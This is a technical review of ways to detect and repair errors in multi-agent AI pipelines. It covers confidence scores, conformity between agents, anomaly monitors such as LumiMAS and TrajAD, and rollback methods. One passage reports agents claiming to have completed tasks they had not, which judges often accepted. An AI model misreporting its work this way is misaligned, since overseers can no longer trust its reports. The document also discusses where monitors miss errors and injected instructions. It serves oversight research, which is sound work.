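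Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, combine an agent's own uncertainty $u$ with the risk $r_p$ that each input is wrong. The agent also reports how far it accepted each input, as a number $\alpha_p$ from 0 to 1. The risk that its output is wrong is then

$$r = 1-(1-u)\prod_p (1-\alpha_p r_p).$$

In one example, four painters each work three eighths of a day, every day for three weeks, and the agents must work out how many hours each painter worked, which is 189. Two agents wrongly divided this by four, and a third got it right. A summarising agent chose the wrong answer and reported its own uncertainty as 0.10. Its acceptance score was 0.9 for each of the two wrong answers, which had risks of 0.20 and 0.30, and 0.3 for the right answer, which had a risk of 0.05. The formula gives a combined uncertainty of $1 - 0.90 \times 0.82 \times 0.73 \times 0.985$, or 0.469, so confidence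 in the final answer drops from 90% to 53%.

The formula treats the two agents' errors as independent, although both made the same mistake in this example. Rejecting an input also always lowers the calculated risk, even if the rejected answer was right.

The method still improved the ranking of answers. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.66, averaged over three tasks and three team structures. It was 0.65 when the researchers treated every input as fully accepted, so most of the gain came from simply counting the earlier agents' doubts. They did not test calibration, so a risk of 0.469 may not mean that 47% of such answers are wrong.

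### Training agents to send and use confidence

In that study, a program calculated the risk from outside. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) describes MASCAL, a method that trains one agent to send a confidence score and another to use it. All the agents started from Qwen3-8B.

The first agent's report contains the subtask, its answer, the supporting evidence or reasoning, and a confidence between 0 and 1. Before giving the confidence, the agent writes a short analysis of what could be wrong. It doesn't write the number itself. A program compares the scores $z_H$ and $z_L$ that the model gives to two special tokens for high and low confidence, and calculates

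$$c = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_H-z_L)}}.$$

Training has four steps.

1. The first agent trains on half of the questions. It earns one reward for right answers and another for accurate confidence, using the same squared-error rule as Hathidara's experiment. An additional training term pushes $c$ directly towards 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.
2. The researchers freeze this agent and have it write reports on the other half.
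3. The second agent trains on these reports with the same rewards, so it meets the mistakes and scores that the first agent really produces.
4. A program hides the first agent's confidence and recalculates how likely the second agent was to write each token. Tokens whose probability changes more than average get more weight when the second agent learns the task.

The researchers tested three ways for agents to work together. In a sequential handoff, the first agent answers part of a question and the second searches for the rest. In report fusion, two agents answer the same part and a third uses both reports. The researchers tested both of these methods on questions that require facts from several documents. In answer review, the second agent checks a complete answer to a logic or mathematics problem.

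The researchers compared MASCAL with single agents and with teams that send no scores, before and after training on the tasks. The table shows results for the trained versions, and for trained MASCAL with the first agent's scores hidden or replaced with random numbers at test time. Each figure is average accuracy over three test sets.

| Set-up | Single agent | Team without scores | MASCAL | MASCAL, scores hidden | MASCAL, random scores |
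|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential handoff | 50.5% | 47.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 49.3% |
| Report fusion | 50.5% | 54.8% | 61.5% | 55.0% | 54.8% |
| Logic review | 71.5% | 73.9% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 73.9% |
| Mathematics review | 72.8% | 72.9% | 78.7% | 77.4% | 73.1% |

MASCAL also beat two methods that train several agents together without confidence scores (MAGRPO and MHGPO) and two that use confidence in debates (ConfMAD and DMAD). The sequential version's lead over the trained single agent was uneven, though. It was only two points (49.3% to 47.3%) on MuSiQue, the question set the search agents had trained on, but eight points on HotpotQA and 15 on 2WikiMultihopQA, which were new to them.

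### Was it the calibration, or just having a score?

The gain depended on meaningful scores. In the sequential handoff, sending random scores was no better than hiding the scores, and in mathematics it was clearly worse. An agent can judge the solution itself when it knows the score is missing, but a meaningless score can mislead it.

In the review tasks, most of the gain did not depend on the score that the first agent sent and probably came from training. In mathematics, MASCAL beat the trained team without scores by 5.8 points, and 4.5 of those points remained when the researchers hid the scores. In the sequential handoff, however, nine of the 11.5 points disappeared without the scores.

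It is still unclear whether the scores must be calibrated or only need to rank right answers above wrong ones. Training improved both. On MuSiQue, the first agent's AUROC, which measures ranking, was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for task training alone. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.097 instead of 0.158 (lower is better). Squaring every score before sending it would test whether ranking is enough, since this spoils the calibration but keeps the ranking. No published comparison includes a test like this. An agent that trains on consistently inflated scores might learn to discount them, so calibration may matter more between agents that have not trained together.

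Fan and colleagues argue that an uncalibrated score can be worse than none. They cite a version trained without the term that pushes $c$ towards the outcome. It reached only 51.8% in report fusion, below the team without scores. But they removed the term only from the second agent's training, so the scores that agent received were as well calibrated as before. The random scores are better evidence that a bad score can do harm.

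The method also worked in longer chains, but the results were less impressive. On questions that took four agents, it had an accuracy of 20.2% and a Brier score of 0.174, compared with 17.2% and 0.674 for the trained team without scores. An agent that always reported 20% confidence would have had a Brier score of about 0.16, so much of the improvement in Brier score could come from learning that most of these answers are wrong.

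To train agents this way, an insurer would need access to the model's token scores and many cases with known answers at each stage. The study doesn't show whether agents built on different models can interpret each other's confidence.

### Do agents follow each other anyway?

A low confidence score is only useful if the receiving agent can set the message aside. Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested this in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, using 11 models and 3,299 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then again after six other agents had given the same answer. GPT-4o, now an old model, gave up 24% of its right answers when the others were wrong, and 38% when the others were wrong but had been right in earlier rounds. An upstream agent that is usually right may therefore be especially hard to contradict, at least if later agents can see its record.

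Distrust also caused errors. When the other agents had been wrong in earlier rounds and then gave the right answer, Llama 3 70B abandoned 70% of the answers it had got right alone. Weng and colleagues count these errors in their conformity rate, although the model was going against the group.

Agents conform more when they are unsure. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four small model families on questions they had initially answered correctly. The models' initial confidence was lower on the questions where they later switched to a wrong answer given by other participants. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models under pressure from a user. GPT-5.4 changed its answer about 16 percentage points more often when it was uncertain. This is a problem for pipelines because a hard case may cause the first agent to err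 and also leave the second too unsure to object.

Expressing doubt in words does not reliably help. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 conformed less when the other participants used phrases such as "I guess it's", but Mistral and Qwen2 conformed more.

These experiments put models under pressure from a group, whereas an agent in a pipeline often receives one message and has evidence of its own. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested that situation with GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Each model answered questions or wrote database queries from good evidence, with and without another agent's message. The models got 2,667 answers right without the message, but 297 of these (11%) became wrong when the models saw it. The rate was 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In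 77 of the 82 cases the researchers examined, the model had copied the wrong answer in the message.

Better reasoning did not reliably prevent this. In many traces, the receiving model cited the right evidence and then gave the other agent's answer. Neither labelling the message as unverified tool output nor instructing the model to put the evidence first made a clear difference. Messages also corrected many wrong answers, so on average they neither helped nor hurt models that had their own evidence.

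### How does a caveat disappear?

The receiving agent may also never learn that a value was in doubt. Suppose the extraction agent writes, "The form reads 03/07, probably 3 July, but 7 March if the customer used the American format." The assessment agent shortens this to "Accident on 3 July, policy in force", and the payment agent reads "Claim approved". Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a choice between two nearly equal options looks the same in the output as a choice that was never in doubt. A completed field can even give the impression that the value has been checked.

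Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured what survives when an agent summarises a conversation for the next one. They scored phrases that limit how a fact may be used from 0 (missing) to 1 (word for word). The average was about 0.80 in summaries of any length and 0.57 in summaries of at most 25 words, while the facts themselves survived almost completely. The limiting phrases included hedges such as "not confirmed", but most categories were about privacy and ownership, so the average does not show how well hedges alone survived.

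The loss can occur even when the original statement was firm. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tracked restrictions that should have stopped a piece of work. When an agent rewrote a restriction around a deadline or as someone else's responsibility, part of it was lost in 28.3% of cases, according to a model acting as auditor. Passing the original record on directly lost nothing.

Asking an agent for a careful summary may not be enough to preserve caveats. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that some models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when the prompt asked them to be faithful to the text. Having a program copy the caveats unchanged is safer.

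### Which remedies help?

The best evidence for a mandatory uncertainty field comes from privacy experiments by Wang, Goyal and colleagues. GPT-5-mini revealed sensitive information in 73% of cases after a vague hint such as "use discretion", but in under 15% after an explicit restriction. A field that correctly listed who could see each item prevented all leaks in 48 tests. When the researchers put wrong entries in the field, information leaked in 44 of the 48 tests.

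Specific information also helped in the study by Gong and colleagues. It helped most to tell the receiving agent exactly where the other agent had made an error. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help. The insurer's field should therefore give the doubtful value, the alternative and a way to decide between them, such as "3 July; possibly 7 March; compare with the garage's invoice". But an agent that never noticed the ambiguity would leave the field empty.

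**Blind first answers.** When Gong and colleagues had the second agent answer before it saw the message, it still switched to the wrong answer afterwards. The blind answer is more useful if a program saves it and compares it with the message. In about 90% of the harmful switches, the message was wrong and the agent's own answer was right, so the two would have differed and the program could have asked for a check. The comparison would also flag cases where only the second agent was wrong.

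Fan and colleagues sent the least confident 20% of answers in the sequential handoff through the same agents again. Accuracy rose by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a fall of 0.17 points when they chose the answers at random. Low confidence was therefore a better way to choose answers to recheck, but the gain was fewer than four extra right answers per 100 rechecks. A check that brings in new evidence would probably do better than repeating the work.

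A low score should not simply delete the message, because right messages are valuable too. If removing a wrong message raises accuracy by $G$ points and removing a right one lowers it by $L$, deletion helps only if the share of deleted messages that are wrong is greater than

$$\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

In the study by Gong and colleagues, this threshold was about 66% for database queries, where 61% of the messages were wrong, so a fairly weak detector might be good enough there. For questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, only 13% of the messages were wrong and the threshold was about 94%, although that estimate rests on just 16 wrong messages. In the insurer's pipeline, where most dates are right, the assessment agent should open the invoice when a date is doubtful, and the original date should stay in the record in case it is correct.

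## What can anomaly detection find that fixed checks miss?

Most of the controls so far compare an output with something specific, such as a rule, a document or an expert's range, so somebody has to anticipate the kind of error. Anomaly detection flags whatever departs from a record of ordinary work, so in principle it can catch an error that nobody thought to write a rule for. But it can also flag correct work that is unusual and miss mistakes that look ordinary.

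### Unusual is not the same as wrong

A detector can look for an unusual output, an unusual sequence of actions or an unusual pattern across the whole system. The table gives examples from the insurer's pipeline.

| What the detector examines | Unusual but right | Wrong but ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| One output | An estimate of €9,000 for a door, because the car is a rare model | An accident date of 3 July instead of 7 March |
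| One agent's actions | The assessment agent opens the policy four times, because the customer changed her cover twice | The agent opens every document once and misreads the invoice |
| The whole system | The number of claims triples in a week, because of a hailstorm | The extraction agent misreads the same share of dates every week |

An agent's actions can reveal problems that its output doesn't show. If the assessment agent approves a claim without opening a single document, the approval looks normal, but the sequence of actions is unusual. Once someone has seen this failure, a fixed rule can catch it with less work, so anomaly detection is most valuable the first time a new kind of failure occurs.

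### Monitoring the whole system

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LumiMAS*, describe a detector that monitors all the agents in a system together. It relies on autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the original from that list. An autoencoder that has trained only on normal runs rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. If $x$ holds the $d$ numbers that describe a run and $\hat x$ is the rebuilt version, the anomaly score is the average squared difference:

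$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(x_i-\hat x_i)^2.$$

The system works in four steps.

1. A logger records when each agent starts and finishes, every call to a language model, every use of a tool and every error.
2. A program turns the log into two series of numbers. One has 35 measurements for each agent's turn, such as its duration, token count, tool failures and repeated actions. The other has 384 numbers for each text that a model writes, which represent its meaning.
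3. One autoencoder learns each series from normal runs, and a third learns from the compressed versions of both.
4. The system flags a run if the third autoencoder's score is above a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score on 200 runs, half of them faulty.

The last step makes the alarm depend on examples of the failures it is meant to find, even though the autoencoders never train on any.

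The researchers simulated more than 2,000 normal runs of each application. They then tested the detector on 100 normal and 100 faulty runs for each type of failure. The agents used GPT-4o mini, and the judge used for comparison was based on GPT-4o, both of which are now old models.

| Type of failure | LumiMAS: faulty runs flagged | LumiMAS: normal runs flagged | Judge: faulty runs flagged | Judge: normal runs flagged |
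|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or unsupported answers | 65% | 12% | 21% | 6% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% | 93% | 11% |
| Malicious instructions from a user (three tests) | 84% | 24% | 90% | 49% |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 94% | 6% | 97% | 87% |
| False information in a database | 61% | 65% | 89% | 30% |
| Average of all seven tests | 77% | 27% | 81% | 40% |

The errors in the first two rows arose by themselves while agents answered questions from public datasets. The researchers caused the other failures deliberately.

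LumiMAS did best when a failure changed how the agents worked. The malicious web page, for example, sent agents from one deceptive link to the next, which made their runs obviously abnormal. False information in a database changes little besides what the agents write, and the detector flagged more normal runs than faulty ones in that case. A version that used only the agents' text did better, flagging 71% of the faulty runs and 28% of the normal ones. But choosing that version requires knowing what kind of failure to expect, which defeats some of the purpose of anomaly detection.

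On average, LumiMAS separated faulty from normal runs somewhat better than the judge did, and it took 0.057 seconds per decision instead of more than eight. The table is discouraging for the insurer, though, because reading 03/07 as 3 July takes the same time, tools and tokens as reading it as 7 March.

### Finding the faulty step

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, to detect errors using examples of both normal and faulty runs. This training makes the detector more like Scout, the small model that locates mistakes, than like LumiMAS. It reads an agent's thoughts, actions and observations, then outputs a verdict and the number of the first faulty step.

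All the faulty runs were synthetic. The researchers started with good runs in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web browsing and simulated household tasks. They inserted a fault at one step, usually in the middle, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the fault had happened. This produced 31,742 faulty runs, which they paired with the originals. Because they chose where to put each fault, they didn't need people to label it. Human reviewers checked a sample of 500 runs and agreed with the marked step in 94.5% of them.

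About a third of the faulty runs still completed the task and were faulty only because they included unnecessary steps, such as cleaning the same object twice. An organisation that pays for every token may want to know about these steps, but they would be a poor reason to stop a correct insurance payment.

In the test, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9% and a recall of 82.5%. The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but if the precision and recall are for the faulty class, they imply that the detector flagged about 17% of normal runs. It scored 53.8% for locating the fault, compared with less than 10% for models without the special training. To succeed, the detector had to name the exact step and at least roughly describe the fault. Liu and colleagues required the description because models could score about 71.5% by guessing the step number without identifying what was wrong.

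The results may also partly reflect how the researchers made the data. In a faulty run, a different author takes over after the fault, so the detector might be detecting the change in writing style instead of the fault. When the researchers left household tasks out of the training, the detection score (F1) on those tasks fell only from 83.8% to 83.1%, although the location score fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. This suggests that the method can transfer to new kinds of work, but the detector could still be relying on writing style, because the researchers made the household runs in the same way.

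### A small model that checks plans

Trajectory Guard, which Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, built to run quickly, asks whether a list of steps suits the task. A standard program first turns the task and each step into 384 numbers. One part of the network compresses the task to 128 numbers. Another reads the steps in order, compresses them to 128 numbers and rebuilds them. Training on 5,752 good runs minimises

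$$L = L_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{rebuild}}.$$

The first term is low when the compressed steps are close to their own task and far from other tasks. The second is low when the network can rebuild the steps accurately. The detector can therefore flag a sensible plan for the wrong task as well as a garbled plan for the right one. Using both terms gave an F1 of 0.92 in validation, compared with 0.82 for the first term alone and 0.75 for the second alone. Simpler methods that averaged all the steps before looking for outliers reached no more than 0.69 on the test set, because one odd step hardly changes the average.

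The detector is over 17 times faster than judge models, as claimed, when it runs on a graphics processor. It took 32 milliseconds in the test, compared with 557 for the fastest judge, a DeepSeek model that Advani used over the internet. On an ordinary processor the detector took 161 milliseconds, which is about 3.5 times faster than that judge. For a pipeline whose agents take many seconds per step, avoiding the cost of a judge matters more than saving half a second.

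GPT-5 created the anomalies by adding one to three out-of-place steps to good runs. In one example, an agent that has to check roaming charges and move a business phone line also looks up maintenance on a transmission tower. The test had 836 altered runs and 1,000 good ones. The detector caught 91% of the anomalies with a precision of 94%, which implies false alarms on about 5% of the good runs. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model used as a judge, did slightly better, with an F1 of 0.95 against the detector's 0.92.

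Advani also tested the detector on real failures, and it flagged 92% of 184 runs from Who&When and 86% of 3,802 from a security benchmark called RAS-Eval. These percentages show very little, because neither set contained any normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. This detector may well have flagged many normal runs from these sources too, since it had not trained on runs from either. It also makes more false alarms on runs of more than ten steps, because 128 numbers are too few to represent a long sequence well, and many Who&When runs are long.

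### Does CHARM catch 89.4% of cascades?

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, reports that a system called CHARM detected 89.4% of error cascades and raised false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. CHARM monitors a pipeline that answers questions in five stages, from interpreting the question, through retrieving documents, to writing the answer. After each stage, CHARM calculates three scores between 0 and 1.

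- $a_s$ is high if the output does not follow from the retrieved documents.
- $a_d$ is high if the meaning has drifted between stages.
- $a_c$ is high if the model's confidence has risen above what its earlier confidence would predict.

CHARM stops the pipeline if

$$0.4\,a_s + 0.4\,a_d + 0.2\,a_c \ge 0.55.$$

The first score is a source check, and only the other two measure unusual changes. The weights also mean that no single score is enough to raise an alarm. An output that flatly contradicts its sources adds at most 0.4, and an unjustified jump in confidence adds at most 0.2.

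The 89.4% refers to 1,500 runs, with agents based on GPT-4o, in which Mishra had planted an error. The errors included replacing the best search result with a false document and using a program to delete hedges such as "possibly". An error counted as detected only if the alarm came no later than one stage after it. Under a looser rule, which accepted any alarm before the final stage, CHARM caught every planted error.

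CHARM caught a smaller share of natural errors. Of 50 runs that had gone wrong without interference, it flagged 38 (76%), and 34 of those looked like cascades on inspection. In the 12 runs it missed, the error appeared only in the final stage. With only 50 runs, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 62% to 87%. Detection of planted errors fell from 91.2% to 84.1% when Mishra added similar but false documents next to the right one, and the false alarm rate rose to 7.8%.

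Some details in the paper are inconsistent. It reports 500 clean runs, but the groups it lists total 600. On one dataset, the three scores together caught 86.1% of cascades and the full system caught 92.5%, although the full system adds only the rule for combining the scores. The 89.4% figure is quoted accurately, but it comes from a test on planted errors, and the 76% is probably a better guide to real ones.

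### Do the alarms come in time?

CHARM provides the best evidence for early detection. On average, it raised alarms at stage 2.1 of five, early enough to stop most of the later work.

Solomon and colleagues use "real-time" to describe how quickly their detector scores a log. They report no test on unfinished runs, and by the end of a run the insurer's payment agent has already paid. TrajAD's design is more suitable because it checks a run at regular intervals and stops the agent before its next step. However, its published results come from finished runs, in which what happened after the fault provides further clues. Trajectory Guard could check a plan before an agent carries it out, but many agents choose each step only after seeing the previous one's result.

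Detection is harder without those later clues. *HINTBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise risky behaviour in agents that nobody has attacked. The best model's average F1 was 80.3% on full runs but 64.4% when the unsafe runs ended right after the first risky action, and the model tended to call those runs safe.

Some of the difficulty comes from how researchers label the training data. The easiest method marks every step of a failed run as failing. But the early steps are often fine and look just like those of a successful run, so a monitor trained this way stops good runs too. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) found fewer false stops when the labels marked the key step where a run went wrong.

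### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 5% of a stage's outputs are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged outputs, or about 30%, are wrong.

More generally, let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $r$ the share of wrong outputs that the detector flags, and $a$ the share of right outputs that it flags. Then

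$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{e}{1-e}\cdot\frac{r}{a}.$$

If 5% of outputs are wrong, there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one. For half of its flags to be correct, the detector has to be 19 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a right one. If it catches 80% of errors, it can flag no more than about 4% of right outputs.

The table applies this to the published results, assuming that 50 of every 1,000 runs are faulty and that each detector performs as it did in its test. The false-alarm rates for TrajAD and Trajectory Guard are calculated from their precision and recall.

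| Detector | Faulty runs flagged | Normal runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| LumiMAS | 38 | 254 | 13% |
| TrajAD | 41 | 162 | 20% |
| Trajectory Guard, synthetic anomalies | 46 | 48 | 49% |
| CHARM, planted errors | 45 | 50 | 47% |
| CHARM, natural errors | 38 | 50 | 43% |

In the LumiMAS tests, where half of the runs were faulty, 75% of the flags were correct on average. If only 5% of the runs were faulty, about one in eight of the same detector's flags would be correct. Interpreting a precision figure therefore requires knowing what share of the test cases were faulty.

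A detector with many false alarms can still help people choose which outputs to review. In the first example, reviewing the 13.5 flagged outputs finds 80% of the errors, while reviewing the same number at random would find 13.5% of them. Only about 1.2% of the unflagged outputs are wrong.

Stopping the pipeline at every flag would interrupt many correct runs. If each of ten stages has a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate, and the false alarms are independent, at least one goes off in 65% of the runs in which every stage was right ($1-0.9^{10}$). Only about 60% of runs in the ten-stage pipeline are free of errors, so about 21% of all runs would finish correctly without an interruption. Fewer runs are affected if the same odd claims trigger several detectors. A detector that gives one result for the whole run, as LumiMAS does, has only one chance to raise a false alarm, while one that checks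 repeatedly, as TrajAD is meant to, has several.

Solomon and colleagues reply that users can raise the threshold, though the system will then miss more failures. They also offer a second stage, in which a language model reads each flagged log and can declare it normal. In their tests with GPT-4o mini, this lowered the average false-alarm rate from 28% to 10%. It also lowered the share of failures caught from 76% to 68% and raised the average decision time from less than a tenth of a second to about ten seconds. If 5% of runs were faulty, about 26% of the remaining flags would be correct, twice the share without the second stage. Adding this stage seems sensible if the insurer has people to review the flags, but the flags are still too inaccurate for stopping payments automatically.

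### When an error looks normal

Anomaly detection has most trouble with errors that leave no trace in the style or course of a run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) collected 616 cases from one benchmark, τ²-Bench, in which agents said they had completed a task but the records showed they had not. Agents that reason at length were no safer, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false success, at 79%. Judges often accepted these runs because of the confident closing message. An insurer would do better to check whether a payment exists than to analyze how the agent wrote about it.

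Faults may also be harder to detect in more concise agents. When Solomon and colleagues repeated their test of unsupported answers with OpenAI's o3-mini, LumiMAS flagged 59% of the faulty runs and 38% of the normal ones, much worse than with GPT-4o mini. They suggest that o3-mini's shorter reasoning left fewer distinguishing patterns. However, detection of biased answers improved slightly, so concise agents don't always make detection harder.

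In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) tested 25 detection methods on 5,200 runs by multi-agent systems, using five current language models. The methods struggled with subtle anomalies and depended heavily on labelled examples. Needing labels is a drawback because the main attraction of anomaly detection is that it might find errors nobody has labelled yet.

A detector can also learn an error as part of normal behaviour. If the insurer's extraction agent has always misread American dates, the training runs will contain many of these mistakes, and a correctly read date might even look slightly unusual. None of the published tests of the three detectors measured how much errors in the training data weaken detection. In the LumiMAS tests with malicious instructions or false data, runs seem to have counted as normal if they contained no attack, so they could still include ordinary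 mistakes.

Liu and colleagues addressed this by having a model check their original runs and discarding about 8% of them. That removes obvious mistakes, but a checking model can miss the same problems the agent missed. The insurer would do better to train its detector on claims that people have checked against the customer's papers.

Finally, a detector can raise more false alarms when the system's normal behaviour changes. Solomon and colleagues added a weather tool to a travel-planning system without retraining the detector, and false alarms rose from 25% to 89% of normal runs. Rewording one agent's description raised them only to 27%. They did not report the effect of changing the language model without retraining the detector, but Ma and colleagues found that detection methods in general were not robust across models.

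The designers suggest retraining the detector, which takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor or a little over an hour on an ordinary one. That is little computing, but collecting new training runs costs more. If an insurer needs as many as the researchers simulated, it would have to collect about 2,000 runs of the updated pipeline and make sure that most are correct. Until then, it can let the detector issue warnings without stopping any work, as Elina recommends for new rules. Many warnings just after a planned update are weak evidence of errors. If the number jumps when the insurer has changed nothing, it should investigate, because the model's provider may have changed the model.

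## What should a pipeline do after a check fails?

A check often fails several stages after the mistake. By then, later agents have built on the wrong result, and in the 95 failed runs described earlier, no response fully removed it. The table compares what wrong state each of the main responses removes and leaves behind.

| Response | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | A slip by the flagged stage itself | Wrong inputs from earlier stages |
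| Replan | The next planned actions | The false belief behind the old plan |
| Roll back | Everything the agents stored after a saved point | Errors from before that point, and anything already sent outside |
| Correct and recompute | The false fact and every result known to depend on it | Results whose dependence nobody recorded, and anything already sent outside |
| Stop | Nothing, although the error spreads no further in this run | All the wrong results stored so far |
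| Ask a person | Whatever the person finds and has the authority to change | Whatever the person misses |

### Why does retrying stage 5 fail?

Suppose the insurer divides its work among five stages. Stage 1 sorts the customer's papers, stage 2 fills in the record, stage 3 checks the cover, stage 4 works out the loss, and stage 5 decides the claim and drafts a letter. Stage 2 has again read 03/07 as 3 July. A judge compares the draft letter with the garage's invoice, dated 18 March, and raises a flag.

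If the pipeline retries stage 5, the agent receives the same inputs, which state that the policy was in force. Those inputs justify approving the claim, so a better model would approve it too. Retries also give the error more chances to get past the check. If the judge catches a wrong letter 80% of the time, and its misses are independent, there is a 49% chance that at least one wrong letter passes in three retries ($1-0.8^3$). That letter might pass only because it no longer mentions the date.

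Replanning may make stage 5 request another document, but "3 July" stays in the record. Rolling back to the start of stage 2 removes the date. However, the agent will probably misread it again unless the pipeline also passes on the reason for the rollback, namely that the accident must have happened before the repair.

### What does the pipeline have to recompute?

A dependency record lists the inputs that went into each output. It extends the provenance record so that the pipeline can trace an input forward to the outputs that used it, as well as an output back to its inputs.

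| Stage | Output | Inputs | After the date is corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Accident on 3 July | Claim form | Correct to 7 March |
| 2 | Rear bumper damaged | Claim form, photographs | Keep |
| 3 | Policy in force | Accident date, policy | Recompute |
| 3 | Customer pays the first €300 | Policy | Keep |
| 4 | Repair costs €1,750 | Damaged parts, price list | Keep |
| 4 | Car was worth €9,000 at the time | Accident date, model of car | Recompute |
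| 5 | Pay €1,450 | All the outputs of stages 3 and 4 | Recompute |

The pipeline follows the links back from the flagged letter until it finds the output that conflicts with the evidence. It corrects that output, invalidates everything that depends on it, and recomputes those results in order. Here it corrects one output, recomputes three and keeps three. Stage 3 now finds that the policy was not in force, and stage 5 refuses the claim.

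A result that depends on a false fact may still be correct. If the policy had started in January, it would have been in force on both dates. The record therefore shows which results to recompute, but not which of them were wrong. It also can't list documents that no agent has read. The corrected date raises the question of who insured the customer in March, and the answer may not be in any document the agents used.

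### Does selective repair work?

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of repair on 150 simulated shopping, travel and customer-support cases. In each case, false records in an agent's memory had led to a wrong answer. The repair program started with the false records already identified, so the test did not cover diagnosis. It deleted those records, traced what depended on them, and kept any step that also cited an unaffected source. It then re-ran only the affected steps that the final answer needed. All the agents used GPT-4o.

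The researchers also repeated the request with the repaired memory to see whether the error returned. The third column below combines their two measures.

| Repair | Right answer at once | Right at once and on the repeat | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had read | 34% | 19% | 4.1 |
| Let a language model decide what to repair | 77% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Follow the dependency record | 85% | 63% | 5.7 |
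| Follow the record, but re-run nearly every step | 84% | 78% | 24.0 |

Following the record produced the most correct answers immediately, but the language model's repairs held more often when the request was repeated (102 cases compared with 94). Re-running nearly every step did best across both requests but cost about four times as much as the selective method. Errors returned most often when a record in memory should have been updated or deleted earlier, and 78% of those repairs failed on the repeated request. Because a repair can correct the answer while leaving the cause in memory, a pipeline should test the repaired state as well as the new answer.

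The savings from selective repair can also be small. In *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?*, Retinraj (2026) had agents running on two models, named in the study as gpt-6-luna and gpt-6.1-sol, make about 15 linked decisions on procurement, scheduling or resource allocation, then changed the facts four times. When the agents recomputed every decision, the whole plan was right after 99.4% of the changes for one model and 100% for the other. When they recomputed only the decisions identified by a model-written dependency record, this fell to 87.6% and 73.3%. The total cost fell by only 3% and 10%, because writing the record also costs money.

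The records were incomplete in the way the insurer's might be. Once an agent found an eligible supplier, it did not look at the alternatives, so its record lacked the information needed when that supplier became ineligible. When Retinraj supplied a complete record, accuracy was 98% and 100%, and the cost fell by more than 40%, not counting the work of producing the record. Deleting about 30% of the links from the model-written records left no plan fully correct. Adding unnecessary links did no visible harm to accuracy, though the agents had to review more decisions. A dependency record should therefore include a link when in doubt.

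The software that runs the agents can log these links as it passes data along. This is safer than having a model reconstruct them afterwards, as *DeFA* (2026) does to find the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) avoids missing links by treating every step as dependent on all the earlier ones, so it re-runs everything after the corrected step. Re-running everything seems the better default for a pipeline with five stages that are cheap to run. The dependency record still helps to find the original error and any letters or stored memories that the false date has affected.

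### What does COCO add to a rollback?

*COCO* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that returns to the stage where an error occurred and gives it a description of the error. A monitoring model checks the output of selected stages while the rest of the pipeline keeps running. If it finds an error, the system uses three mechanisms to respond.

- Contextual rollback restores the stage's saved state and adds the failed output and a diagnosis to its prompt. It also rewords the prompt slightly to encourage a different line of reasoning.
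- Bidirectional reflection sends the stage the type of error, the reason for the objection and a suggested correction. The stage considers whether the objection is valid before it writes a new answer.
- Heterogeneous cross-validation uses a different model as the monitor, so that the two are less likely to share a blind spot.

The researchers tested COCO on arithmetic with large numbers (GSM-Hard), multiple-choice questions from many fields (MMLU-Pro), writing short Python programs (MBPP) and writing sentences that connect given concepts (CommonGen-Hard). A tool called AFlow built the pipelines. The table shows the scores when the pipelines ran on Qwen3-8B.

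| System | GSM-Hard | MMLU-Pro | MBPP | CommonGen-Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B alone | 68.1 | 58.9 | 66.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 |
| Pipeline without COCO | 64.0 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 83.9 | 69.9 |
| COCO, Llama-3.1-8B as monitor | 69.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 | 74.4 |
| COCO, Qwen3-8B as monitor | 68.8 | 66.6 | 76.6 | 84.8 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model | 72.1 | 72.5 | 81.2 | 87.1 | 78.2 |

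The claim that COCO closes 53.9% of the gap to the larger model comes from the unrounded means:

$$\frac{0.7437-0.6986}{0.7822-0.6986} \approx 0.539.$$

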